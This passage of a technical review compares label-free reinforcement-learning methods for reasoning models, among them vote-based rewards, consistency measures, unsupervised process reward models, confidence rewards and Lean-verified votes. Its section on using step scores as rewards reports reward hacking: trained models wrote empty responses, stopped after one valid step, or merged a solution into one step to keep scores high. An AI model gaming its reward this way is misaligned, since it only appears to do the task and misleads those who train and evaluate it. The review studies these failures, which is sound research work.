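Scoring steps can make a wrong vote more harmful. With a plain vote, a rollout that answers 6 when the vote is 8 gets the same negative advantage on every token. If training instead rewards the change in score from one step to the next, the penalty falls mainly on the step that counts the cuts correctly, because the chance of answering 8 drops sharply there.

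The hard score is even more lenient towards bad steps. If each continuation has only a 20% chance of reaching the target, at least one of eight will reach it 83% of the time.

*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) points out that the soft score is also a noisy estimate. For a step with a true success rate of 0.75, a score based on eight continuations has a standard deviation of about 0.15, so a step that scores 0.875 is not reliably better than one that scores 0.75. More continuations reduce this noise but cannot correct a wrong target, as Wang and colleagues found for extra rollouts in a vote.

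Sampling also takes a lot of compute. Scoring 16 rollouts of 10 steps each takes 1,280 continuations per question, or eight for each step. In *P2S*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues consider the compute required prohibitive for long chains.

A score can measure whether reasoning is valid when a program can check each step. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such a reward for models that predict what code does. One wrong intermediate value removes the credit for that step and every later one. If a chain has five equally weighted steps and the second is wrong, it gets only a fifth of the step reward, even if a later error offsets the earlier one and the final answer is correct.

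### Continuations that agree with each other

Self-consistency sampling checks whether continuations agree, without comparing them to a target. *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling* applies it to multiple-choice questions about images. In most of the experiments, the program keeps the first 80% of a chain and has the model finish it four or eight times, adding slight random noise to the image each time. The consistency reward is

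c(N − A)/N

where N is the number of continuations, A is the number of different answers among them and c is a weight. With four continuations, complete agreement gives 0.75c and two different answers give 0.5c. Training adds this to an answer-key reward and a format reward, so the method is not label-free.

The idea is that correct reasoning leads to the same answer every time, while faulty reasoning leads to different answers. To test the claim about correct reasoning, the researchers took 100 correctly reasoned solutions from each of six benchmarks, removed the final answers, and had the model supply each one four times. It gave an average of 1.0 to 1.1 different answers per solution. The researchers did not run the same test on faulty solutions.

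Faulty chains can be just as stable. By the paper's formula, a chain that leaves the model guessing among four options produces an average of 2.7 different answers in four continuations. If the chain leads to one option 90% of the time, the average is 1.4, whether that option is right or wrong. A model that has already cancelled the sixes in 16/64 will probably answer 1/4 every time. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), a study of models that use tools, reports that its measure of agreement between rollouts rose from about 0.5 to 0.75 during training, but notes that agreement would also be high if all the rollouts were equally inappropriate.

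The gains in accuracy depended heavily on the training algorithm. Adding the consistency reward to an algorithm called RLOO raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 57.8% to 65.5%, but adding it to GRPO raised the average only from 63.6% to 64.5%. The RLOO run took 38% longer.

The researchers also checked correct answers by hand after training with the consistency reward, again 100 per benchmark. The share with flawed reasoning was 21.2%, down from 25.0% for the original model, and it fell on all six benchmarks. The declines were similar when two language models acted as judges. If the samples were independent, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in twelve. The improvement may not come from the consistency reward, because there is no count for a model trained on the answer key alone.

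### Chains that point to their own answer

CoVo, short for consistency and volatility, is a label-free method that examines how a chain approaches its answer. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, collect all the different final answers from a question's rollouts and measure how probable each one is after every step of a chain. Let state s be the question plus the steps written so far. The distance from that state to an answer y is

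d(s, y) = −(1/|y|) Σ_j log p(y_j | s, y_1 … y_(j−1))

where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. The distance is small when the model would readily give that answer from that state. CoVo then calculates two numbers for each chain:

- Consistency is the share of states that are closer to the chain's own final answer than to any other.
- Volatility is the position of the last state that is closer to another answer, as a fraction of the chain's length.

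The tempting answer to the bat-and-ball question is 10 cents, and the correct one is 5 cents. A ten-state chain that assumes 10 cents from the start has a consistency of 1.0 and a volatility of 0. In another chain, the first six states point to 10 cents, then the model sets up the equation and the last four point to 5 cents. This chain has a consistency of 0.4 and a volatility of 0.5.

CoVo puts rollouts with the same final answer into a group of size G and gives them all the same reward. It represents each chain as an arrow whose length is its consistency and whose angle is its volatility, adds the arrows, and divides the length of the result by G. This works out as

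reward = (1/G) √(Σ_i Σ_j Con_i Con_j cos(Vol_i − Vol_j))

Only differences in volatility within the group affect this reward. In a group with one chain, volatility has no effect, although the paper states that the reward falls as volatility rises. If all chains in each bat-and-ball group resemble the examples, the 10-cent group gets a reward of 1.0 and the 5-cent group gets 0.4.

Because the group shares one reward, CoVo cannot use the steps to favour a sound chain over an unsound one with the same answer. The only other part of the reward is a curiosity bonus, which encourages variety by rewarding steps to which the model assigned lower probability, whether or not they are valid.

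Zhang, Yao and colleagues trained three models on mathematics problems without labels. Their MATH-500 results were almost identical to those of plain voting:

| Model | Before training | Votes | CoVo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 47.0% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6% | 67.8% | 68.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 76.4% | 78.2% | 78.4% |

On 500 problems, these gains over voting amount to one or two problems. The researchers report that CoVo's reward stayed accurate more steadily during training than the vote did. They hoped to prevent the collapse in which a model answers 0 to everything. But if a model strongly tends to answer 0, every state may already point to 0, which makes the chain perfectly consistent.

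Another problem with consistency is that the first state contains only the question, so a chain can reach a consistency of 1.0 only if the model already favours its final answer before writing any reasoning. A chain written to justify an answer the model has already chosen would show the same consistency but have low causal importance.

The main argument for CoVo is that correct chains were more consistent than incorrect ones. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, average consistency was 0.82 for correct responses and 0.24 for incorrect ones. On CommonsenseQA, the averages were 0.89 and 0.27. Average volatility on MATH-500 was 0.27 for correct responses and 0.82 for incorrect ones.

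Early commitment can predict correctness on ordinary questions and still indicate a shortcut on hard ones. But Zhang, Yao and colleagues compared chains by whether their answers were right, not by whether their reasoning was sound. Their averages also combine different questions, so they do not show whether correct minority chains are more consistent than wrong chains that win the vote on the same question, which is where CoVo would need to improve on voting.

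The expert labels in ProcessBench would allow a more direct test. If consistency tracked soundness, then among solutions with correct answers, it should be lower for those in which experts marked an error than for those in which they marked none. Zhang, Yao and colleagues do not report this comparison.

### Rewarding a change of mind

A different approach rewards each step for how much it increases support for the final answer. Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Induced Outcome Potential*, developed this method, called SIOP, for models that search for documents over several turns. Each turn consists of some reasoning, usually a search, and the documents found. SIOP groups final answers by meaning and gives turn t the reward

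r_t = w(c) × [log p(c | first t turns) − log p(c | first t − 1 turns)]

where c is the group containing the rollout's own answer and p is the model's estimated probability of giving an answer in that group. The weight w(c) depends on how many rollouts gave the answer and how well the documents support it. If the correct answer is known and has all the weight, the formula rewards turns for making the correct answer more probable.

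When the rewards for all turns are added, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving w(c) times the logarithm of the final probability divided by the initial one. SIOP can therefore rank answers very differently from CoVo. Suppose the model initially gives 10 cents a probability of 60% and 5 cents a probability of 10%, and that every chain ends with 95% for its own answer. As before, 6 of 16 rollouts answer 10 cents and 5 answer 5 cents. Ignoring document support, the totals are:

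| Final answer | Weight | Initial probability | Total reward for turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents (tempting guess) | 0.375 | 60% | 0.17 |
| 5 cents (correct) | 0.313 | 10% | 0.70 |
| A mistake in one rollout | 0.063 | 1% | 0.28 |

The correct derivation gets a higher reward than the guess because it has to overcome the model's initial prediction. But the isolated mistake also gets a higher reward, because SIOP measures how strongly a turn shifts the model's prediction, and a false statement can shift it strongly. SIOP also adds a final-answer reward equal to w(c), which still favours the larger group.

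The document check uses evidence from outside the model. SIOP multiplies each answer's share by e^(ηr), where r is the support from documents and η sets its influence. A correct answer with 40% of the rollouts overtakes a wrong one with 60% only if η times the difference in support exceeds log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. Hu and colleagues warn that misleading documents can cause a wrong majority, in which case the check may not help.

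On seven question-answering benchmarks, Qwen3-4B gave exactly the expected answer to 36.0% of questions on average after SIOP training, compared with 34.4% with votes and 37.1% with GRPO and an answer key. Qwen3-8B scored 38.8% with SIOP, 37.4% with votes and 38.8% with GRPO. Removing SIOP's reward for individual turns lowered the 4B score to 34.6%, so that reward seems to matter, though all these scores measure only final answers.

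### Confidence in each step

SCOPE uses the model's confidence in its steps to choose the voted answer. In this method, by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, the confidence at each position is

C = −(1/k) Σ_j log P(j)

where the sum covers the k most probable next tokens. It is high when one token has almost all the probability, because the others then have very low probabilities. SCOPE averages C over the tokens in each step, then averages the steps, and uses the result as the weight of that rollout's vote.

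Suppose a wrong answer has three votes and the correct answer has two. With votes weighted by confidence, the correct answer wins if the average confidence of its chains is more than 1.5 times that of the wrong answer's chains. In the earlier question, where a wrong answer led by 45 chains to 40, the average would only have to be more than 12.5% higher. A wrong answer with fewer votes than the correct one can also win this way if its chains have high enough confidence.

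Averaging by step gives a 5-token step as much weight as a 100-token one, so long steps don't dominate. The paper claims this identifies logical errors exactly where they occur. But SCOPE combines the steps into one number before the vote and then rewards whole rollouts for matching the winning answer.

SCOPE also divides the rollouts into subgroups. Each subgroup gets its own answer from a weighted vote over a random sample of all the rollouts, so less common answers sometimes win. SCOPE sets the subgroup size to balance agreement against variety.

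Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 41.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with SCOPE, compared with 37.0% for plain voting. For Qwen3-8B, it was 62.2% compared with 58.2%. The researchers also tested the two parts separately:

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2024 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2025 | Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain votes | 16.5% | 9.9% | 47.1% | 27.4% |
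| Step confidence only | 16.7% | 11.1% | 47.9% | 26.9% |
| Subgroups only | 20.4% | 11.8% | 47.7% | 28.4% |
| Both | 22.5% | 14.9% | 52.7% | 31.0% |

Step confidence made little difference alone but added 2.1 to 5.0 points when combined with subgroups. During training, the voted answers were right 30.7% of the time, compared with 25.4% for plain voting. These are gains in choosing answers and don't show that the steps were sounder.

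### Results that several rollouts share

The most literal way to measure agreement on steps is to compare intermediate results across rollouts. Yan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ConsensusBench*, took correct solutions by five models from four developers, using only problems with at least three correct solutions. GPT-5.2 then extracted the conclusions that appeared consistently, such as a formula or the solution to part of the problem. The researchers call these consensus nodes, and the 5,577 problems have an average of 6.8 each. A program scores a new rollout by the share of nodes it finds in the text:

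node coverage = (nodes found in the rollout) / (all nodes for the problem)

They tried three ways of combining node coverage with an answer-key reward: averaging the two, taking the higher one, or training first on node coverage and then on answers. Qwen3-4B-Base reached 66.6% accuracy on MATH-500 with the third method and DAPO, a variant of GRPO, compared with 58.4% for the answer key alone. Results were less consistent with GRPO, where the same method raised MATH-500 accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4% but lowered GSM8K accuracy from 92.1% to 83.0%.

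It is unclear whether the gains came from reaching more of the shared conclusions. In the successful DAPO run, accuracy on the ConsensusBench test problems rose from 84.1% to 87.2%, while node coverage fell from 77.4% to 76.7%. Averaging the two rewards raised coverage to 78.4%, but made responses to easy MATH-500 problems about six times as long without improving accuracy on them. A model may be able to increase its coverage just by writing down more intermediate results.

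Node coverage also predicts correct answers only moderately well. For DeepSeek-V4-pro, which had no part in creating the nodes, a random correct response scored higher than a random incorrect one 63% of the time. For three of the models that supplied solutions, the figure was between 66% and 77%. The program checks for matching text, so an unsound derivation can match a node if it contains the right intermediate value, and a valid but unusual method may miss several nodes.

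Yan and colleagues need an answer key to select the correct solutions. A label-free version could select rollouts that match the voted answer, but if the vote were wrong, shared errors would become nodes. In the rope problem, the claim that 4 pieces need 4 cuts would be rewarded. Using solutions from several developers' models might reduce this risk, but rollouts from a single model are more likely to share a misunderstanding.

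Zhong, Liu and colleagues compare a rollout with a single reference chain instead. Given the true answer, the model writes several chains that lead to it, and the chain that makes the answer most probable becomes the reference. During training, a step earns a reward if it makes a later part of the reference chain more probable. If a wrong voted answer replaced the true one, the model would write a justification for the error, and training would reward steps that lead towards that justification.

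Related methods look for other patterns in the steps. *MileGPO* (2026) compares rollouts by software agents to find milestones and traps, then adds credit for progress between them to the reward for reaching the final goal. *SARL* (2026) uses no labels. It maps the steps and the transitions between them and rewards the structure of the reasoning, but a chain with the right structure can still contain a false calculation.

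## Can a step scorer be trained without labels, and how does it compare with supervised ones?

The label-free methods above compare answers, continuations or matching text, so they do not directly check whether a step is valid. A process reward model (PRM) is meant to check this, but developers usually train PRMs on labels from people or labels derived from an answer key. Neither kind of label exists for the problems where label-free training would be most useful.

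### Learning from human step labels

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) describes how OpenAI built PRM800K, its set of human step labels. OpenAI collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions and kept about three-quarters of the labels after filtering. It accepted only labelers who agreed with its own reference labels at least 75% of the time. According to *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025), labelers mostly saw wrong-answer solutions that an earlier PRM had ranked as the most convincing.

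A PRM gives each step t a probability r_t of being correct. These probabilities imply how likely each step is to be the first wrong one:

P(first error at step j) = r_1 × … × r_(j−1) × (1 − r_j)

Suppose a three-step chain restates the fraction 12/24, strikes out the 2s and concludes that the answer is 1/4. If the PRM gives the steps a 90%, 40% and 30% probability of being correct, there is a 10% chance that the first error is at step 1, a 54% chance that it is at step 2 and a 25% chance that it is at step 3, which leaves an 11% chance of no error. If a human has marked step 2 as the first error, training raises the 54% probability.

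ProcessBench tests whether a judge can identify the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. Naming a neighbouring step gets no credit. The judge's F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on solutions with errors and its accuracy on solutions without them.

Checking final answers cannot replace checking the steps. Of the 759 flawed Omni-MATH solutions in ProcessBench, 259 have the correct answer, so checking against even a perfect answer key would pass 34% of them. It also would not locate the error in the other 500. Majority voting on final answers has the same limits and adds errors whenever the majority is wrong.

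### Replacing the labels with a model's own judgment

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, by Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, introduces a PRM called uPRM that learns without step labels or answer keys. It takes its training signal from an ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which sees a solution with a marker after each step. To test whether step j is the first error, a program puts a plus after every earlier step and a minus after step j. It then reads off the probabilities the model gives to those markers:

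score(j) = log p_j(−) + Σ_(t<j) log p_t(+)

This is the logarithm of the earlier formula, with the language model's probabilities in place of the PRM's. If the language model gave the three steps above the same probabilities as the PRM did, step 2 would score highest, at −0.62.

The paper's baseline scores each solution separately. uPRM instead scores about 13 solutions together, joined into one long text with their proposed labels. The earlier solutions and labels serve as worked examples for the model, so a set of labels scores well if each label is plausible given those before it.

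This creates a problem like the one where every rollout answers 0. If all solutions carry the same label, such as "no error", the model picks up the pattern and assigns a high probability to each repetition. The researchers therefore subtract a penalty when more than about three-quarters of the labels in a batch are either "no error" or "first step wrong".

The PRM itself is a copy of the same language model with a small number of trainable parameters. During training it proposes an error position for each solution, the original model scores the whole batch, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring proposals more likely. The full objective is

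expected joint score + γ × average entropy of the PRM's predictions

The entropy term stops the PRM from becoming certain too soon. With γ = 1, its predictions were almost fixed by step 400, and with γ = 9 they stayed nearly uniform. The researchers chose γ = 3 from the training curves. Training took 5.5 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 4.25 hours for a supervised PRM on the same data. Once trained, uPRM scores one solution at a time.

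uPRM was trained on the solutions in PRM800K without their labels, but OpenAI had selected many of those solutions using answer checks and a PRM trained on human labels. The experiments don't show how well uPRM would learn from solutions that hadn't been selected this way.

On the four parts of ProcessBench, uPRM's F1 was 8.5 to 13.3 points higher than the baseline's. The paper's largest gain was in accuracy on flawed Omni-MATH solutions, which rose from 19% to 34%. uPRM still missed or misplaced two-thirds of those errors, and it approved only 48% of the flawless solutions.

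The baseline was also weak because the model had to judge each step without writing anything. Zheng and colleagues had earlier asked the same Qwen model to write eight critiques of each solution and taken the majority verdict, which gave an average F1 of 52.2, compared with 48.4 for uPRM. Most of the gap came from the easy GSM8K problems. However, uPRM needs only one quick reading of each solution.

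### Scorers that need to know whether the answer was right

Several other methods avoid step labels but still need an answer key. *FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) labels every step of a solution as correct if the final answer is right and as wrong if it is not. Many of these labels are false, since about half of ProcessBench's Omni-MATH solutions with right answers contain a wrong step.

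FreePRM reduces the effect of noisy labels by dividing its prediction for each step among "right", "wrong" and a third option called the buffer. Suppose a step is labelled "right" and the PRM assigns 20% to right, 20% to wrong and 60% to the buffer. Ordinary training would give a loss of −log 0.2, or 1.61. If the buffer counts towards the label, the loss is −log 0.8, or 0.22, so a doubtful label changes the PRM less. Training counts the buffer only some of the time, at random, because otherwise the PRM could assign all the probability to the buffer and learn nothing.

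FreePRM also gives extra weight to the last step, where the answer is the best guide to correctness. With 20% of the data, the random buffer raised average F1 from 28.5 to 34.3, and the extra weight raised it to 49.1. But results varied erratically with the amount of data. F1 fell to 41.7 with 40% of the data and rose to 53.0 with the full dataset.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) presents TIPS, which trains a judge much as answer-key training teaches a model to solve problems. The judge reads a solution, writes out its reasoning, labels each step and predicts whether the final answer is correct. It receives a reward of 1 if the prediction is right and 0 otherwise. The step labels are not rewarded, yet after training on 3,200 solutions, the F1 of Qwen3-4B-Thinking rose from 60.3 to 85.2.

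This is direct evidence that a reward on the final output can improve intermediate judgments as a side effect. The paper gives a lower bound on how much the judge's written thoughts must reveal about the steps, measured in bits:

information about steps ≥ H(D | R) − H(error rate) − H(D | Y, R)

H stands for uncertainty, D for whether the answer is correct, R for what the judge can infer before writing, and Y for the true step labels. The last term is the uncertainty about the answer's correctness that remains given the true step labels. In ProcessBench, knowing whether a solution contains an error leaves at most 0.11 bits of uncertainty on GSM8K and 0.70 on Omni-MATH, where flawed solutions often have correct answers. If a judge always predicts correctness accurately but can infer nothing about it before writing, the bound is therefore at least 0.89 bits on GSM8K but only 0.30 on Omni-MATH.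 TIPS still scored 80.0 on Omni-MATH, so the bound understates what the judge learned.

The side effect disappeared when the judge had a shortcut. When Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way, it became better at predicting which answers were wrong, but its ability to locate errors peaked early and then declined. Qwen3-4B-Instruct gained only 0.7 points of F1 when it had to give its labels without writing out its thoughts, compared with 13.9 when it could write them out.

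*StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) argues that an explicit reward for each step label is critical to training a judge, and it obtains the labels by checking sampled continuations against known answers. TIPS reached a high score without step labels, though with a different base model. Both methods still need known final answers. If a voted answer replaced the answer key in TIPS, every wrong vote would reward the judge for rejecting sound solutions.

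The scores below come from all these papers. They show what each kind of supervision has achieved, but the base models vary in size and age, so supervision alone does not explain the differences in score.

| Judge | Supervision used to train it as a judge | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, marker probabilities | none | 49.8 | 26.6 | 37.2 |
| uPRM (14B) | none | 58.3 | 39.8 | 48.4 |
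| Qwen2.5-14B, eight written critiques | none | 69.3 | 41.3 | 52.2 |
| FreePRM (7B) | answer correctness | 74.2 | 40.1 | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | human step labels | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | sampled continuations and a stronger model | 87.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| TIPS (4B) | answer correctness | 89.5 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| o1-mini, prompted | none | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

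uPRM is about 8 points behind the PRM with human labels and 37 behind TIPS. The strongest entry is a reasoning model with no special training as a judge, which suggests that general reasoning ability matters at least as much as step labels.

### Choosing among sampled answers

A PRM can also replace majority voting for choosing among a model's solutions. Gadetsky and colleagues report that uPRM beat majority voting by up to 6.9 points with a budget of up to 256 solutions. They got that result with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and a tree search, in which the PRM's scores also determine which partial solutions to continue. Choosing the finished solution with the best score was 2.8 points less accurate, which left an advantage of about 4 points over voting. With larger models, voting was harder to beat and the tree search reduced accuracy.

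FreePRM's best results also came from weaker models. With eight solutions per problem on MATH-500, it beat the vote by 10.4 points for MetaMath-Mistral-7B and 11.2 points for Muggle-Math-13B.

Fan and colleagues compared selection methods on the same eight solutions per problem by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged over five benchmarks:

| Selection method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 67.8% |
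| PRM trained with SCAN on sampled continuations | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, prompted | 72.8% |
| TIPS | 73.3% |
| Perfect choice among the eight | 78.1% |

TIPS closed about half of the gap between the vote and a perfect choice, but the same model without TIPS training closed almost as much. The judge was also a newer reasoning model than the one that wrote the solutions, so it may sometimes have solved the problem itself and chosen the solution with a matching answer, which doesn't require judging the steps. Older methods that learn from answer correctness did worse, and three of the four versions tested were less accurate than the vote.

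Answer selection is a poor measure of how well a PRM recognises sound steps, because a PRM can be much worse than another at finding errors and still choose answers equally well. When choosing among eight solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, uPRM selected a correct answer 60.1% of the time, and nine supervised PRMs did so between 60.0% and 60.8% of the time. Math-Shepherd's PRM and the 7B PRM trained on PRM800K both reached 60.4%, although their average F1 scores for finding errors on ProcessBench are 31.5 and 56.5.

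### Using step scores as a reward

Gadetsky and colleagues also used uPRM as the reward in reinforcement learning and compared it with sPRM, a PRM of the same design that they trained on the human labels. The reward for each response was approximately its lowest step score. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 47.3% on three benchmarks when trained with uPRM and no answer key, and 43.2% when trained with the answer key instead. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 54.3% and 52.6%, respectively.

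With uPRM, both of these models completed all 532 training steps and showed no sign of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task. With sPRM, the 7B mathematics model collapsed in under 50 steps and the smaller one after several hundred. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B collapsed with both rewards, around step 30 with sPRM and around step 100 with uPRM. Adding an answer-key reward for a tenth of the data did not reliably help, and in one case the collapse came earlier.

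The two PRMs failed in different ways. Models trained with sPRM learned to write almost nothing, and sPRM gave these empty responses a score of about 0.65. Qwen2.5-7B trained with uPRM learned to write one correct step and stop. When asked for the values of n that satisfy |2n − 7| = 3, it wrote only that either 2n − 7 = 3 or 2n − 7 = −3, and uPRM gave this response a score of 0.99.

In the second failure, every step in the response is valid, but the chain is unsound because most of it is missing. When the lowest step score sets the reward, each additional step can only lower the reward or leave it unchanged, so a model can protect its reward by stopping after an obvious first step.

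To find out why uPRM was more robust, the researchers trained a third PRM by supervised learning on uPRM's labels. This PRM did not reward empty responses, so the difference seems to come from the labels rather than the training algorithm. But the model being scored learned to put its whole solution into one long step, so there was only one step to score. The collapses under sPRM and uPRM were visible without an answer key because the responses suddenly became much shorter.

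These experiments compare uPRM with answer keys and another PRM, but not with votes or confidence. He and colleagues used different data and settings for the vote-trained model that lasted around 1,000 steps, so we can't tell from step counts alone which reward is more stable.

### Adding a step scorer to a confidence reward

In *PRISM*, Ghimire, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B for 300 steps, or about six passes over the data, using token entropy, average log-probability or self-certainty as a confidence reward. Accuracy rose sharply in the first pass with all three rewards but later fell, earliest with token entropy and latest with self-certainty. Over the course of training, reward and accuracy were almost uncorrelated, so a rising reward did not show whether the model was improving.

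Self-certainty also barely separated right from wrong answers to MATH-500 problems. Zhao and colleagues had found significantly higher self-certainty in correct responses, but a significant difference in averages can still leave too much overlap to identify individual errors. After training with Intuitor, which rewards self-certainty, the model was more confident in both its right and wrong answers.

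PRISM adds scores from GenPRM-7B, an existing PRM that writes a critique before judging each step. PRISM therefore needs no labels for its own training problems, but it depends on the supervision that went into GenPRM. Its PRM reward combines the lowest step score m with a score c for whether the solution is complete:

PRM reward = 2mc / (m + c)

A response with m = 0.95 and c = 0.1 gets only 0.18, which discourages writing one correct step and stopping. PRISM then uses GRPO to compute separate advantages for the PRM reward and self-certainty, and adds them.

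The PRM reward failed on its own too. Accuracy in training first rose and then dropped suddenly while the reward continued to climb, because the model had stopped putting its answers in the required box. Self-certainty happened to encourage boxed answers, which is why the researchers combined the two. The final results were:

| Training | 3B, GSM8K | 3B, MATH-500 | 3B, Minerva | 7B, GSM8K | 7B, MATH-500 | 7B, Minerva |
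|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 57.8% | 9.6% | 57.1% | 61.4% | 12.1% |
| Answer key | 84.6% | 67.2% | 25.7% | 67.9% | 72.0% | 34.2% |
| Intuitor | 1.1% | 12.4% | 0.4% | 46.6% | 69.8% | 36.8% |
| PRM only | 74.6% | 62.0% | 0.4% | 51.4% | 58.0% | 20.2% |
| PRISM | 82.3% | 63.6% | 29.4% | 84.3% | 73.2% | 37.9% |

Ghimire and colleagues report that PRISM beat Intuitor by an average of 34 points. The gap was 54 points for the 3B model, whose performance had collapsed by the end of Intuitor training, and 14 points for the 7B model. Most of the 7B model's gap comes from GSM8K, since PRISM led by 3.4 and 1.1 points on the other two benchmarks. The untrained 7B model scored below the 3B model on GSM8K's school-level problems, so it was probably losing many points because of how it presented its answers.

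The comparison is good evidence that a step scorer can keep confidence training from collapsing. It is weaker evidence about the best accuracy each method can reach, because it uses the final checkpoint, and Intuitor's accuracy had peaked much earlier. The researchers measured only final answers, so it is unknown whether PRISM's chains contained fewer wrong steps.

### Noisy labels and unfamiliar errors

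PRMs inherit mistakes from their training labels. Yang and colleagues note that automatic step labels can be less reliable than human or model judgments, although keeping only labels on which different methods agree can help. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), human reviewers corrected 46 of 450 automatic labels, about 10%. A language model produced the labels for *PRO-Step* (2026), a PRM for models that search for documents, and people agreed with 84% of them. In a separate check by a stronger model, agreement beyond chance was 0.82 for answers but only 0.12 for whether an intermediate reasoning step added anything useful.

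Labels can also be accurate but unbalanced. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues found that 70.2% of their step labels were "correct" under one labelling rule, so a judge could earn a high reward by approving nearly every step. They had to discard many positive examples for training to work.

Detection gets worse as problems get harder. From GSM8K to Omni-MATH, F1 falls from 70.8 to 21.0 for Skywork-PRM-7B, from 68.2 to 44.3 for the PRM trained on PRM800K, and from 58.3 to 39.8 for uPRM. Zheng and colleagues attribute the especially steep fall of some PRMs partly to labels based on reaching the right answer, which become less trustworthy when right answers often follow wrong steps.

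The Omni-MATH portion of ProcessBench may be too easy a test for judging current models, since its solutions come from models of 2024 and earlier. *Hard2Verify* (2025) uses errors that frontier models made naturally on open-ended problems, and it counts any step that builds on a mistake as wrong. According to *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), Hard2Verify contains 200 proofs for 80 olympiad-level and Putnam problems. A scorer like uPRM would be most valuable for proofs, because they have no short final answer to vote on. However, uPRM's published tests do not include such proofs.

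uPRM is limited most by which errors its base model can already detect. In the 12/24 example, the model gave the cancelling step a 40% chance of being correct, so the most plausible label marked that step as wrong. A model that treated cancelling digits as valid might give the three steps 90%, 95% and 95%. "No error" would then be the most plausible label, with a probability of 81%, and the PRM would be trained to score the method as correct. Scoring solutions together could make this worse, because each cancellation accepted as correct becomes an example for judging the next. The model's own votes would reward the same mistake, so adding uPRM would give little protection unless uPRM's base model missed different errors.

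## Does checking the voted answer also improve the steps?

Several newer methods keep the vote but test its result before rewarding it, to guard against mistakes a model makes consistently. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* describes these verifiers as a response to training in which a wrong consensus displaces the correct answer.

Checking an answer does not check the steps that led to it. A program can confirm that 16/64 = 1/4, but a rollout that divided the numerator and denominator by 16 gets the same reward as one that struck out the sixes. None of the papers on these methods measured whether the model's reasoning steps became sounder, so any claim about soundness is an inference from what each method checks and which rollouts it rewards.

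### A proof before the reward

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, let a vote propose an answer and a formal proof decide whether to reward it. They use Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. The procedure for each question is:

1. The model samples 8 rollouts, and the most common final answer becomes the candidate.
2. A language model translates the question and the candidate answer into up to 8 formal statements.
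3. A second language model selects a statement that means the same as the original.
4. A third makes up to 16 attempts to prove the statement, and Lean checks them.
5. If Lean accepts a proof, every rollout with the candidate answer gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. Otherwise, a fallback reward called ResZero applies.

Steps 2 to 4 don't use the model's chains. In one example from the paper, the problem is to find the maximum of xy(72 − 3x − 4y), where x and y are positive and 3x + 4y is less than 72. The prover showed that the answer is 1152 using its own argument, regardless of what the rollouts contained.

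A failed search for a proof does not mean that the answer is wrong, since the translation or the search may have failed. Giving every rollout zero would leave GRPO nothing to learn from, and rewarding the majority anyway would bring back the original problem. ResZero instead gives these rewards:

rollout with the voted answer: −cα + cα²

any other rollout: α(z − z̄) + cα²

Here α is the voted answer's share of the rollouts and c is 0.01. For a rollout outside the majority, z is the share of the other minority rollouts that gave the same answer, and z̄ is the average of z over the minority. In the earlier example, eight rollouts answered 7, 7, 7, 4, 4, 9, 2 and 5, and the correct answer was 4. If Lean finds no proof for 7, the advantages are:

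| Answer | Advantage with a majority vote | Advantage with ResZero |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (voted, wrong) | +1.29 | −0.06 |
| 4 (correct) | −0.77 | +1.59 |
| 9, 2 and 5 | −0.77 | −0.99 |

ResZero barely penalises the wrong majority here but strongly promotes the runner-up, and it would do so even if the runner-up were also wrong. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, between 78% and 85% of the groups with a wrong voted answer contained no correct answer, so ResZero could only promote another error in those groups.

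### How JURY-RL compares with votes and answer keys

Chen and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 competition problems and tested them on nine benchmarks, which covered mathematics, code, following instructions and general knowledge. The average scores were:

| Model | Before training | Votes | Answer key | JURY-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 24.0 | 32.6 | 35.6 | 35.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.0 | 30.9 | 31.5 | 31.9 |
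| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5 | 41.4 | 43.9 | 43.9 |

Models trained with JURY-RL scored about as well as models trained on the answer key and 1 to 3 points higher than models trained on voting. Their answers also stayed more varied. With several attempts at each mathematics problem, they scored 1.6 to 4.1 points higher than the models trained on the answer key. For single attempts at mathematics, the paper's figures for Qwen2.5-7B conflict. The model trained on the answer key is 1.5 points ahead in averages over many samples, but the JURY-RL model is 1.5 points ahead in a separate comparison.

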